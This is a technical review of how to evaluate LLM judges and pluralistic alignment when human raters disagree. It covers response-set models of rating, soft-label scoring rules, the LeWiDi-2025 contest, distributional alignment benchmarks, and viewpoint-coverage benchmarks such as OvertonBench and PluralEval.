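A 50–50 forced-choice vote on whether a comment is toxic can have very different causes. Half the raters may be sure it is toxic while the other half are sure it isn't. Or every rater may find both answers reasonable and pick one at random, in which case they don't really disagree. An evaluator can't tell which happened from the votes alone.

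Guerdan and colleagues describe how raters' views turn into votes with a short formula for each item:

O = F(Eθ)

- θ is the share of raters who hold each response set when they rate carefully.
- E gives the probability that a rater reports a different response set by mistake, for example by overlooking an option.
- F gives the probability that a rater picks each option under forced choice, given the response set they would report.
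- O is the share of votes that each option ends up with.

Leave out mistakes for the moment, and suppose that raters who find both answers reasonable pick "not toxic" nine times in ten.

| What raters find reasonable | Share of raters (θ) | Chance of picking "toxic" (F) | Votes for "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| Only "not toxic" | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 40% | 10% | 4% |
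| All raters | 100% | | 34% |

"Toxic" gets 34% of the votes (its vote share), but 70% of raters find it a reasonable answer and include it in their response set (its acceptance share). The acceptance share of "not toxic" is also 70%, so acceptance shares can add up to more than 100%.

Suppose an evaluator runs a judge many times on this comment, and its response sets have the same shares as people's. The judge differs from people only in picking "toxic" nine times in ten when both answers are reasonable. Its vote share for "toxic" is then 30% + 36% = 66%. The majority label is "not toxic" for people and "toxic" for the judge, so the usual test marks the judge wrong on this item.

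Mistakes have a smaller effect here. Suppose raters who find both answers reasonable overlook one of them 10% of the time, and are equally likely to overlook either. Then 36% of all raters report both answers, and 32% report each single answer. The vote share of "toxic" becomes 32% + 3.6% = 35.6%, barely different from 34%.

### Working backwards from the votes

An evaluator normally has only the votes and wants to work out θ from them. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without mistakes, this is possible only if the task has one option for every response set. They call such a task fully specified.

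The proof is by counting unknowns. With two options, the votes provide one independent number, because the two shares must add up to 100%. The three response-set shares also add up to 100%, which leaves two unknowns. In F, the column for "both" is a mixture of the columns for the single answers, so many combinations of response-set shares can produce the same vote shares.

The same votes can fit a very wide range of acceptance shares, even if the evaluator knows how undecided raters choose. Suppose raters who find both answers reasonable pick "not toxic" nine times in ten, and 34% of all votes are for "toxic". The acceptance share of "toxic" could be 34%, if no rater finds both answers reasonable. It could also be 100%, if 73% of raters find both reasonable and the other 27% find only "toxic" reasonable.

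Adding a third option, "both", removes the problem as long as raters use it whenever both answers seem reasonable. The votes are then 30%, 30% and 40%, which equals θ.

This gets unwieldy with longer lists, because n options allow 2ⁿ − 1 response sets, or 31 for a scale from 1 to 5. Guerdan and colleagues faced this problem with summaries that eight people had each rated from 1 to 5, so they merged the scale into two categories, counting 4 and 5 as positive. An evaluator who needs the full scale could let raters mark a range, such as "3 to 4", which reduces the possibilities to 15.

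### Measures that rank the same judges differently

An agreement measure depends on what the evaluator keeps from the ratings.

| Type | What the evaluator keeps | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | The option with the most votes | Hit rate, the share of items on which people and the judge have the same top option |
| Soft | The vote share of every option | Squared error or KL divergence between people's and the judge's vote shares |
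| Hard response set | All options whose acceptance share reaches a threshold | Coverage, the share of items on which the judge's top option is one of these |
| Soft response set | The acceptance share of every option | Squared error between people's and the judge's acceptance shares |

Nearly all tests of judges use hard measures. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for chance agreement, but they are also hard measures because they compare single labels.

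The next table compares three imaginary judges on the comment from the example, using one measure of each type. The threshold for coverage is 50%, and lower squared errors are better.

| Judge | Same top option as people? | Squared error, votes | Top option acceptable to people? | Squared error, acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same response sets as people, but picks "toxic" when both are reasonable | No | 0.20 | Yes | 0 |
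| Never finds both reasonable, and answers "toxic" in 34% of runs | Yes | 0 | Yes | 0.13 |
| Always answers "not toxic" | Yes | 0.23 | Yes | 0.58 |

The judge with people's own response sets ranks last on the hard measure and first on the soft response-set measure. The judge that copies the vote shares ranks first on the soft measure. Coverage can't distinguish the three judges, because people find both answers acceptable and any choice passes. It seems better suited to checking whether a judge's single answers are defensible than to choosing between judges.

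Guerdan and colleagues also give a general condition. Two measures can rank judges the same way in every case only if one is a monotone transformation of the other, meaning that whenever one goes up, so does the other. This is slightly too strong as stated, because cross-entropy, another soft measure, equals KL divergence plus a term that depends only on the human votes. The two therefore always rank judges identically on the same data, although neither is a monotone transformation of the other across different sets of human votes. The worked example is still enough to show that forced-choice and response-set measures can conflict. But neither the theorem nor the example shows how often this happens with real judges. The proof puts all the weight on a single item, and many of the conflicts might cancel out over hundreds of items.

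### The experiments

The first version of the study was a single case study in which five commercial language models rated the toxicity of comments from Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments with human ratings. The usual method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected when the researchers took response sets into account. In the final version, which has 11 rating tasks and nine models, Guerdan and colleagues report that the usual method can select a judge that performs up to 31% worse. Both figures are worst cases.

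A version from August 2025 describes the procedure, which used eight judges, including GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Besides toxicity, the judges assessed whether one sentence follows from another, whether summaries are relevant, coherent, fluent and factually consistent, and whether chatbot replies are understandable. The researchers took 200 items per task and ran each judge ten times per item, using both a forced-choice prompt and one that asked for every option that could reasonably apply.

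Guerdan and colleagues scored the judges on two practical tasks. In content filtering, a platform removes an output if the acceptance share of the bad rating reaches a threshold, and a judge does well if it leads to the same decisions as people's ratings. In prevalence estimation, an evaluator estimates what share of a system's outputs are, for example, toxic, and a judge does well if its estimate is close to the one from people's ratings. The researchers then measured how much worse the results on each task were when an evaluator picked the judge by an agreement measure instead of by its performance on that task.

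The judges broke ties very differently. For example, in runs where a judge picked "not fluent", the probability that it would also have accepted "fluent" ranged from about 0.10 to 0.53 depending on the judge. Two judges can therefore accept the same answers and still vote quite differently.

Picking the wrong measure sometimes did no harm. On one of the sentence tasks, the judge with the best Cohen's kappa also estimated prevalence best. On fluency, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did best on one version of KL divergence. An evaluator who chose GPT-3.5 Turbo for that reason would have misjudged the share of fluent summaries by an additional 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. In an example on the study's code page, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranks only fourth by forced-choice agreement.

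On average across tasks, the response-set measure led to the best choice of judge, however many raters found both answers reasonable. Hard measures led to poor choices even when few raters did. Soft measures did better, and the best of them nearly matched the response-set measure until 20% to 30% of the raters who picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one.

The study is inconsistent about which soft measure is best. KL divergence compares two sets of vote shares, h for humans and j for the judge, and its value depends on which comes first:

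KL(h, j) = Σₖ hₖ × log(hₖ/jₖ)

The main text recommends KL(h, j) and warns against KL(j, h), but a caption in the appendix says the reverse. The formula gives some reason to believe the main text. In the example, the judge that always answers "not toxic" gets an infinite KL(h, j) because it never gives an answer that 34% of people give, while its KL(j, h) is only 0.42. KL(h, j) therefore heavily penalises a judge for ignoring an answer that people find reasonable. However, a judge run ten times may miss a rare option by chance and also get an infinite penalty. Adding a small constant to every share keeps the penalty finite.

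### The human response sets were simulated

The biggest weakness is that no human rater in these experiments gave a response set. The datasets contain only forced choices, so the researchers had to construct the rest. They assumed that a fixed share β of the people who picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. If v is the vote share of the positive option, its acceptance share is then

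acceptance = v + β(1 − v)

In the worked example, 66% of raters picked "not toxic", and 36 of those 66 percentage points came from raters who found both answers reasonable. So β is 36/66, or about 0.55, and the formula gives 0.34 + 0.55 × 0.66 ≈ 0.70, as it should.

The researchers tried a range of values for β, taken from their measurements of the judges, but used the same value for every item within a task. A single value is implausible for clear cases. With β = 0.3, a comment that nobody called toxic still gets an acceptance share of 30% for "toxic", so a platform that removes comments at a threshold of 30% would have to remove every comment. This matters less for the toxicity task, where the researchers deliberately sampled comments that people disagreed about.

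The same assumption probably makes one of the paper's proposals look better than it is. An evaluator who already has forced-choice data can ask a few people both questions, estimate β from their answers, and use it to convert the old votes into acceptance shares. In the experiments, this worked almost as well as knowing β exactly, with only 100 pairs of answers according to the main text, or 200 according to the appendix. But the simulated raters had one β per task. If real raters tend to let mild jokes pass and flag possible slurs, a single estimate will be wrong for both kinds of comment.

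The main result is also somewhat circular. Both practical jobs define the right decision by acceptance shares, so a measure that compares acceptance shares has a built-in advantage. The experiments show how much an evaluator can lose by using votes when acceptance is what counts, but they can't show that acceptance is the right criterion.

### Equal error rates and error-free judges

The model assumes that raters with the same response set for an item are equally likely to make mistakes, whereas the Dawid–Skene model gives each rater separate error rates. Guerdan and colleagues made the simpler assumption so that they could study the overall effect of mistakes, and they acknowledge that it may not hold. They also assume that raters who find the same options reasonable choose between them with the same probabilities. In practice, however, a cautious rater might always choose "toxic" when in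 doubt, while another never does.

To test the effect of rating errors, the researchers ran further simulations with invented items. They drew people's response sets at random, created judges by adding random noise to them, and then added errors to the human ratings. Squared error on acceptance shares remained about as reliable as before. This is reassuring only for errors unrelated to the differences between judges. If most raters don't recognise a slur, a judge that also misses it will score better than one that identifies it. The researchers also show mathematically that errors that move the human ratings towards one judge's ratings can change the ranking.

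The simulations also assume that judges make no errors, but Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that judges give inconsistent scores when run again on the same text. Guerdan and colleagues ran each judge ten times, which partly addresses this by including the variation in the judge's measured shares. Repeated runs don't address the effect of changing the prompt. *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, reports that models changed their label for the same ambiguous item nearly every time the researchers altered the prompt template or the order of the categories. A judge's tie-breaking may therefore depend partly on how the evaluator listed the options. Guerdan and colleagues did not test this systematically, though they suggest that evaluators check it.

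Finally, the framework covers only ratings with separate options. It doesn't directly apply to a judge that gives a score from 1 to 100.

### Choosing a rating format and a measure

The first recommendation is to add a clearly defined "maybe" option to the task before collecting any ratings, or a "tie" option when raters compare two responses. The definition is needed because a rater who chooses "unclear" could mean that both answers are reasonable, that they lack information, or that they didn't understand the question, and only the first meaning provides information about the response set.

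Where an extra option isn't practical, Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking for response sets and comparing acceptance shares. This can cost more because it can take raters more effort. For old forced-choice data, they suggest using the small sample with both questions or, if that is impossible, a soft measure instead of a hard one.

All of these except the hard measure need several ratings per item, because one rating can't show how views are spread. In the existing datasets, the sentence tasks have 100 ratings per item, the summaries mostly have eight, and the chatbot replies have only three. If the true vote share is 34%, the typical sampling error is about 5 percentage points with 100 raters, 17 with eight and 27 with three. Three raters can still be useful for averages over many items, but not for deciding whether a particular item is borderline.

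An evaluator who applies a statistical correction still has to make this choice of format. Prediction-powered inference, for example, combines many ratings from a judge with a few from people, which it uses to correct the judge's bias. If the human ratings are forced choices, the corrected figure in the worked example will be close to 34% rather than 70%, however many judge ratings the evaluator adds.

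Which of those two numbers is right depends on the decision. A children's platform might want to remove any comment that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic. It should then remove the comment in the example, and of the three imaginary judges, only the one with people's response sets would do so. A forum for adults might remove a comment only if most people would call it toxic when made to choose. It should then keep the comment. That same judge would wrongly remove it, based on the judge's 66% vote share, so the ordinary majority-vote test would be correct to mark the judge down.

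## Scoring against the spread of human answers

A forum operator who wants to know how people would vote on a comment needs the vote shares, not only the winning label. An evaluator can keep the shares as a soft label and check whether a model's answers are spread the same way. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, call this aim distributional pluralism, meaning that the model should give each answer as often as people in a stated population do. It differs from presenting the range of reasonable views in one response (Overton pluralism) and from answering from a requested perspective (steerable pluralism).

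### Measuring the gap

Let hₖ be the share of people who choose answer k, and mₖ the share of the model's answers that are k. Three common measures compare them:

cross-entropy = −Σₖ hₖ × ln mₖ

total variation = ½ × Σₖ |hₖ − mₖ|

Jensen–Shannon divergence = ½ KL(h, a) + ½ KL(m, a)

Here a is the average of h and m, and KL is the divergence from the previous section. Total variation is the easiest to interpret because it is the share of the model's answers that would have to change for the two spreads to match.

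Suppose people split 60/30/10 among three answers. The table compares a model that always gives the first answer, one that splits its answers 50/30/20, and one that matches the human split exactly.

| Measure | Always the first answer | 50/30/20 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score against the majority label | 100% | 50% | 60% |
| Agreement with a random person | 60% | 41% | 46% |
| Total variation | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
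| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy | infinite | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The first two rows favour the model that ignores 40% of people, and the last three favour the exact match.

The exact match still has a cross-entropy of 0.90, because cross-entropy includes the disagreement among people. On an item where everyone agrees, a perfect model scores 0. A dataset with more disagreement therefore gives every model a worse cross-entropy, so scores are comparable only on the same items. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the same warning about weather forecasts, because some places and seasons are harder to predict than others.

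Total variation can be small even when a model never gives an answer that some people chose. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people split 70/20/10 and a model answers 70/30/0. The distance is only 0.1, the same as for the 50/30/20 model above, whereas cross-entropy would be infinite. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting missing answers separately from the overall distance.

### Why the log score rewards the true shares

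Cross-entropy can also be calculated one rater at a time. If a rater answers y, the model's log score is ln m_y, the logarithm of the probability it gave to that answer. The average of this score over the population is Σₖ hₖ × ln mₖ, which is cross-entropy with the sign reversed.

A model gets the best average by reporting the true shares. Adding a little probability to answer k raises the average at a rate of hₖ/mₖ. For the 50/30/20 model, the rates are 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, 0.3/0.3 = 1 and 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, so the model raises its average by moving probability from the third answer to the first. It can keep improving until all the rates are equal, which happens only when m = h.

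Gneiting and Raftery call a score strictly proper if only reporting the true distribution gives the best expected result. The Brier score, which squares the differences between the predicted probabilities and the observed answer, is strictly proper.

Agreement with one rater rewards a model for putting all its probability on the most popular answer rather than matching the spread of human answers. The average agreement is Σₖ hₖ × mₖ, so adding probability to answer k raises the average at a rate of hₖ, however much probability that answer already has. In the example, putting everything on the most popular answer raises agreement from 46% to 60%. Scoring against the majority label has the same problem. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) makes this point about classification accuracy in general, which depends only on the predicted label.

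Total variation works well if the evaluator knows the true shares, but it can mislead when there are few raters. Suppose 90% of people answer "no" and 10% answer "yes", and five people rate the item. All five will say "no" more than half the time. On average, a model that reports the true 90/10 split will be 0.118 away from the raters' shares, while a model that always says "no" will be only 0.100 away. Squaring the differences fixes this, because the true shares then have the lowest expected error for any number of raters.

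A proper score also rewards matching the raters' mistakes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) proves that when some labels are wrong, the log score no longer favours the true probability. If 90% of people would answer "no" when careful, but raters accidentally flip one rating in ten, about 82% of the recorded ratings are "no", so the model that reports 82% gets the best expected score.

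### The 2025 Learning with Disagreements contest

Learning with Disagreements is a series of contests in which teams build systems to predict how people's ratings are spread. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third contest, which had two tasks. Systems predicted the soft label of each item in the first task and each rater's individual answer in the second.

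The organisers used cross-entropy in earlier contests but replaced it because of what they call counterintuitive properties. For the two datasets with separate categories, they used Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation. For the two with rating scales, they used Wasserstein distance, which multiplies each amount of misplaced probability by how far it has to move. If every rater chooses 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, a prediction of 2 has a Wasserstein distance of 1 and a prediction of 6 has a distance of 5, while the total variation is 1 in both cases.

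The table shows results for the first task, where lower is better. The baseline gives every item the most frequent distribution in the training data. Opt-ICL won overall, and twinhter came third.

| Dataset | Items | Ratings per item | Baseline | Opt-ICL | twinhter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 4 to 6 | 1.170 | 0.746 | 0.835 |
| Irony in nine languages, yes or no | 18,778 | about 5 | 0.518 | 0.422 | 0.447 |
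| Paraphrases, rated −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | 3.231 | 1.200 | 0.983 |
| Inference, from VariErr NLI | 500 | about 4 | 0.595 | 0.449 | 0.233 |

Fifteen teams took part, and the best systems clearly beat the baseline on every dataset, though the gain on irony was small. Opt-ICL's Manhattan distance of 0.422 on irony means its predicted share of "ironic" ratings was off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. In the second task, Opt-ICL was the only system to do significantly better than the baseline on irony, with an error rate of 28.9% against 31.6%.

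However, the raters' shares are rough estimates. If 30% of people would find a reply ironic, the share among five raters differs from that figure by 17 percentage points on average. A system that knew the true share would score about 0.35 on such an item, not far from Opt-ICL's average. One team trained its system to minimize this distance directly and tied for first place on irony. This may be partly because leaving out rare answers improves the score when there are few raters.

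The three best systems first predicted each rater's answer and then combined the answers into a soft label. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes the winning entry, a language model that receives earlier answers from the rater whose answer it predicts. Leonardelli and colleagues report that these examples greatly improved its results, while facts such as the rater's age and gender had little effect. Information about a rater's nationality and ethnicity did improve the results of some smaller models.

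On the paraphrase and inference datasets, the leading systems also used the raters' written explanations. This probably made their results better than they would have been from the text alone, because an explanation often reveals the label.

Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data. The contest therefore shows that a system can predict the answers of a few people whose earlier ratings it has seen, which is easier than predicting the spread of answers in a wider population. For one pair of questions, about whether someone had seen "an alien craft" and whether they had "ever seen an alien", the four raters gave similarity scores of −1, −3, 5 and 4. A system could learn which raters tend to give high scores without learning how common each view is in the wider population.

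### Describing opinions and reproducing them

An evaluator also has to decide how to get a distribution out of a model. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared three ways:

- Read off the probability that the model gives each option as its next word.
- Ask the model for 30 answers in a row, as if it were sampling people.
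- Ask the model to state the percentages.

The study used 100 questions from US opinion surveys, 100 from international surveys, and a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. The models had to answer for a group such as Democrats or women. Some prompts also included the group's actual answers to five similar questions. The table shows the average total variation between the models' answers and the group's actual answers.

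| Model | States percentages | Gives 30 answers | Next-word probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Giving every option the same probability would score 0.363. All the models did better when they stated percentages or gave 30 answers, and worse when Meister and colleagues used the raw next-word probabilities, which tend to concentrate on one or two options. The same happened when the prompt described a biased coin and gave the exact chance of heads, so the problem is not just a lack of knowledge about people.

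Meister and colleagues conclude that models can describe a group's opinions better than they can simulate them. Part of this gap comes from the small number of simulated answers, since even 30 random draws from the true distribution would have a distance of 0.115 from it. If this sampling error combines with the error in the stated percentages as independent errors do, Opus's distance would rise from 0.226 to about 0.25, well short of its actual 0.325. GPT-3.5's would rise from 0.291 to about 0.31, which explains nearly all of its gap. The results therefore support the conclusion well for Opus but poorly for GPT-3.5. Both models are old, and current ones may sample better.

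The models also relied on stereotypes. When asked to answer as Democrats, they chose "very unlikely to read" 13% of the time on average, while real Democrats chose it 33% of the time. The gap shrank a lot when the prompt included the group's real answers to similar questions.

The right method depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Stated percentages work for testing whether a model can estimate a survey result. But if thousands of users each ask a model for a book recommendation, what matters to them is the spread of its recommendations. A developer who needs simulated survey answers can combine the two methods by asking the model for percentages and then drawing answers from them with a random number generator.

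### Coverage of free-text answers

Shares are hard to calculate for free text, because nearly every response is different. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, instead measure which parts of the range of human responses a model reaches:

1. Collect human responses to a prompt and an equal number of model outputs.
2. Use a language model to turn each text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings are usually close together.
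3. For every human response, find the distance to its 15th-nearest human neighbour. The median of these distances is the radius ε.
4. Draw a neighbourhood of radius ε around each human response.

Coverage is the share of human responses with at least one model output in their neighbourhood. The in-boundary rate is the share of model outputs that fall in the neighbourhood of at least one human response. These measures correspond roughly to recall and precision in AmbigQA, but they don't require a list of acceptable answers.

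In an example, four people suggest uses for a rope: "Lasso cattle", "Lasso cows and steer", "Create a swing" and "Wear it as a belt". The model suggests "Lasso cattle", "Create a swing" and "Use it as a lash". Its first suggestion is close to both lasso responses and its second matches the swing, so coverage is 3/4. The lash isn't close to any human response, so the in-boundary rate is 2/3.

Yang and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each at a low and a high temperature. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. The tasks were to come up with uses for a rope, list ten unrelated words, and write a short piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. As a comparison, they measured how well a second, equally large sample of human responses covered the first.

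| Task | Coverage, models | Coverage, people | In-boundary rate, models | In-boundary rate, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Unrelated words | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Fan fiction | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The models' outputs were nearly always similar to something a person had written, but they missed more than half of what people wrote, and missed unusual responses most often. Raising the temperature increased coverage of the rope responses from 0.21 to 0.50 but also produced a few more outputs unlike any human response. Larger models did not consistently do better, and combining several models' outputs still left coverage below the human level.

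The figure of 0.89 for people largely results from how Yang and colleagues chose the radius. By definition, half of the human responses have at least 15 others within ε, so a new sample of the same size will almost certainly reach them. The ratio between models and people is more informative, but it also depends on the radius. For the rope, models reached 40% of the human level with the standard radius, 21% with a smaller one and 60% with a larger one. Models scored below people in every case, so that finding is more reliable than the size of the gap.

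The method also relies on nearby vectors representing similar texts. To check this, two people and two language models judged 600 pairs of neighbouring texts. For the rope, they found the human response and the nearest model output clearly similar in 77% of covered cases and 23% of uncovered ones. For the fan fiction, only 32% of covered passages had events clearly similar to those in the nearest model passage, compared with 11% of uncovered ones. A covered passage can therefore be quite different from anything the model wrote.

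Another problem with the fan fiction comparison is that the models wrote complete stories of 200 to 250 words in reply to a bare request, while the human texts were excerpts of that length that fans had published online. Some of the difference probably comes from the task. The rope result is better evidence, but it covers only small open models and one prompt. More varied prompts might have covered more of the human responses.

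Coverage also ignores how often a model gives each kind of answer. A model that suggests a lasso 1,900 times and covers every other kind of answer in its remaining 100 outputs could have high coverage, though most users would see only the lasso. Coverage is therefore a weaker test than checking whether the model gives each kind of answer as often as people do, even though the paper uses the term "distributional pluralism".

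### What a close match can hide

Soft labels need many ratings per item, like the 100 in ChaosNLI. Adding more items doesn't remove the sampling error from the average distance, because distances are never negative and so the errors can't cancel. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) steers judges, without retraining them, towards the spread of human ratings. It scores the judges on individual ratings as well as on the share each rating received, and notes that both results still depend on which ratings are available.

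Matching the spread of human answers can also be undesirable. If 30% of people believe that antibiotics cure colds, a model that matches the population will give that wrong answer to three users in ten. A more useful answer would be that antibiotics don't cure colds, with an estimate of how many people think otherwise if the user asks. Wu and Bodhwani make a similar distinction between learning what people believe and deciding how a system should act on it. Matching shares makes most sense for simulating a survey, or for questions of taste on which no answer is wrong.

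A model may match the answers of a whole population yet make large errors for the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size and a choice between options A and B. The table shows how often people and the model choose A.

| Group | People | Model | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Second group | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
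| Both together | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The model swaps the two groups' opinions, but the overall distance is zero. A researcher who used it to predict each group's response to a new policy would get both predictions wrong.

Reporting the distance for each group reveals the error, but it needs more data. If an evaluator divides 1,000 ratings of a question among 20 equal groups, each group has only 50, and the typical sampling error is about 4.5 times as large as for the whole sample. Small groups will seem to differ from the model, and from one another, partly by chance. Wu and Bodhwani recommend publishing each group's size and the uncertainty of its shares along with the distances.

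## Evaluating answers to questions on which values differ

Matching the spread of opinion in a population does little to help someone who asks a chatbot about gun laws, because that person sees only one response. An evaluator needs a way to judge whether that response is good. Researchers have tried counting the viewpoints it covers, asking people on opposite sides whether they approve of it, and predicting how a chosen jury would rate it. These methods often favour different responses.

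### Three kinds of model and three kinds of benchmark

Much of this research uses the framework in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of views that a society finds acceptable at a given time.

A later benchmark includes the question "Should the government impose stricter gun control measures or protect broad Second ..." An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable views, a steerable one argues for whichever side the user requests, and a distributionally pluralistic one favours stricter laws in 61% of its answers if 61% of people do.

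Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Under the second condition, popular mistakes also count as reasonable, which matters for questions that are partly factual.

They also describe three kinds of benchmark:

- A multi-objective benchmark reports several scores separately, so that a gain on one can't hide a loss on another.
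- A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether a model can shift the balance between objectives on request.
- A jury-pluralistic benchmark models the ratings of different people and combines them by a stated rule.

We can compare the designs using three hypothetical responses to the gun question. Response A argues for stricter laws, response B gives each side one short paragraph, and response C describes six viewpoints. Scoring against a majority label would favour A.

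### OvertonBench: do people feel represented?

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measure how many viewpoints a response covers by asking the people who hold them. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, works as follows:

1. They chose 60 questions that turn on values, 15 of them about US politics.
2. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity and also balanced by political party. Each person took three questions, which gives about 60 people per question.
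3. For each question, participants wrote down their own view and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. A program grouped people who voted alike, and each group counts as one viewpoint.
4. Participants also rated responses from eight models, from 1 to 5, on how well each represented their perspective. A response covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4, which means "mostly represented".

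coverage = (viewpoints covered)/(viewpoints found)

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage across questions. A weighted version counts each viewpoint in proportion to how many participants hold it.

The program found six viewpoints on gun control. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws, and about 5% accepted some regulation but affirmed Second Amendment rights. A response that covers only these two viewpoints has a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33, and a weighted coverage of 0.66. If response A represents only the first, its coverage is 0.17 and its weighted coverage is 0.61. Response C could get 1 on both measures if it represents all six viewpoints.

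The eight models averaged 0.39. Covering exactly one viewpoint per question would score 0.169, which implies that a typical question has nearly six viewpoints and that the average model covered a little over two. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the models covered it raised the score to only 0.687.

The models' scores were close together, from 0.35 to 0.41, and only Gemma 3 27B was significantly below average. The ranking also depended heavily on the questions. OpenAI's o4-mini came first on the political questions but last on the others by the weighted score. DeepSeek V3, the overall leader, had the lowest unweighted score on the political questions.

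Poole-Dayan and colleagues also suggest a possible trade-off between coverage and neutrality, because models with higher coverage tended to look more politically slanted in an earlier study. The correlation was −0.41 across seven models, and one at least that strong would arise by chance more than a third of the time.

Small groups are a bigger problem. With 60 people per question, a viewpoint held by 5% is represented by three people. Suppose people with a given viewpoint would rate a response 3.7 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Three of them will give an average rating of 4 or more roughly 45% of the time, but 37 of them, the size of the stricter-laws group, will do so only about 7% of the time. Small groups can therefore count as covered by chance, and the unweighted score gives each of them as much influence as the largest group. This may be one reason models do better relative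 to simple baselines on the unweighted score than on the weighted one. On the weighted score, only DeepSeek V3 beat the 0.524 that a model would get by covering just the largest viewpoint on every question.

### How accurate is the automated judge?

Recruiting people for every new model is expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict each participant's ratings. They gave it the participant's written view and ratings of other models' responses to the same question. On the 15 political questions, its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Averaging the participant's other seven ratings gave predictions that were off by 0.70, so Gemini was only slightly more accurate.

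They report a much more impressive rank correlation of 0.88 between the models' human-based and judge-based scores. But they replaced human ratings with the judge's for only one model at a time, and the 0.88 seems to come from comparing rankings in which the other seven scores were still human. Ranking all eight models by the paper's judge-based scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh in the human ranking to first in the judge's. Some reshuffling is unsurprising because the human scores are close together, but this result is weak support for using the judge to choose between models.

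A judge asked directly which response is better may also rely on its own opinion of the question. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that models which write balanced answers to contested questions still take sides when they act as judges. For example, they tended to say that cranberry juice doesn't help prevent urinary infections, although studies have had mixed results. Asking the judge to predict how a particular person would rate a response at least gives it a target other than its own opinion.

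### PluralEval: viewpoints from Reddit

OvertonBench finds only the views that people express when a researcher asks them. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) uses discussions that people started themselves. Its method, PluralEval, splits the comments in a thread into single claims, groups claims that make the same point, and checks how many of those points a model's response covers. The accompanying dataset, WildSCOPE, has about 1,200 Reddit threads.

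Claims are narrower than OvertonBench's opinion groups. A thread on gun control might contain the claims that rural police take too long to arrive and that locked storage prevents accidents. Response B could state each side's main positions and still omit both claims.

Mundada and colleagues found that models cover fewer views once the prompt reveals what the user believes. People often reveal their opinion when they ask about politics, so a model that covers many views in reply to a neutral question may cover far fewer in an ordinary conversation.

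A peer reviewer objected that the method mostly gives a claim from a few comments the same weight as a very popular one, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male. Mundada and colleagues replied that they would describe the results as specific to Reddit, and that the method also works with other sources. The chair of the review asked for evidence that people see higher-scoring responses as more pluralistic. The researchers say they checked whether a program matches claims correctly, but that doesn't provide this evidence, because a response can mention a claim in a way that the people who believe it find dismissive.

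An earlier test, in *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024), had a similar weakness. For each of 3,132 situations, such as taking down the website 4chan, it counted how many values on a prepared list, such as free speech, a response reflected. A language model generated the lists and people reviewed them, so a value that the model left out could easily still be missing after the review.

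### Longer responses and invented views

Response C would do well on any measure of coverage, although many users would find six viewpoints tedious. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that an OvertonScore always improves as a response adds perspectives, even though a longer response is harder to read and a new perspective may put off people who hold another. "Always" is slightly too strong, because the score depends on human ratings, and people may feel less represented if their view gets one line in a long list. The objection applies more directly to PluralEval, where another matching claim can only raise the score.

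Length also varies between models for reasons unrelated to fairness. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) found in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that training a raw language model to be an assistant makes its responses longer, and that one response then combines information from several of the raw model's answers. An evaluator could set a length limit or adjust for length, as OpenAI does on HealthBench.

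A model can also pad its response with views that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting coverage together with validity:

validity = (views in the response that people hold)/(all views in the response)

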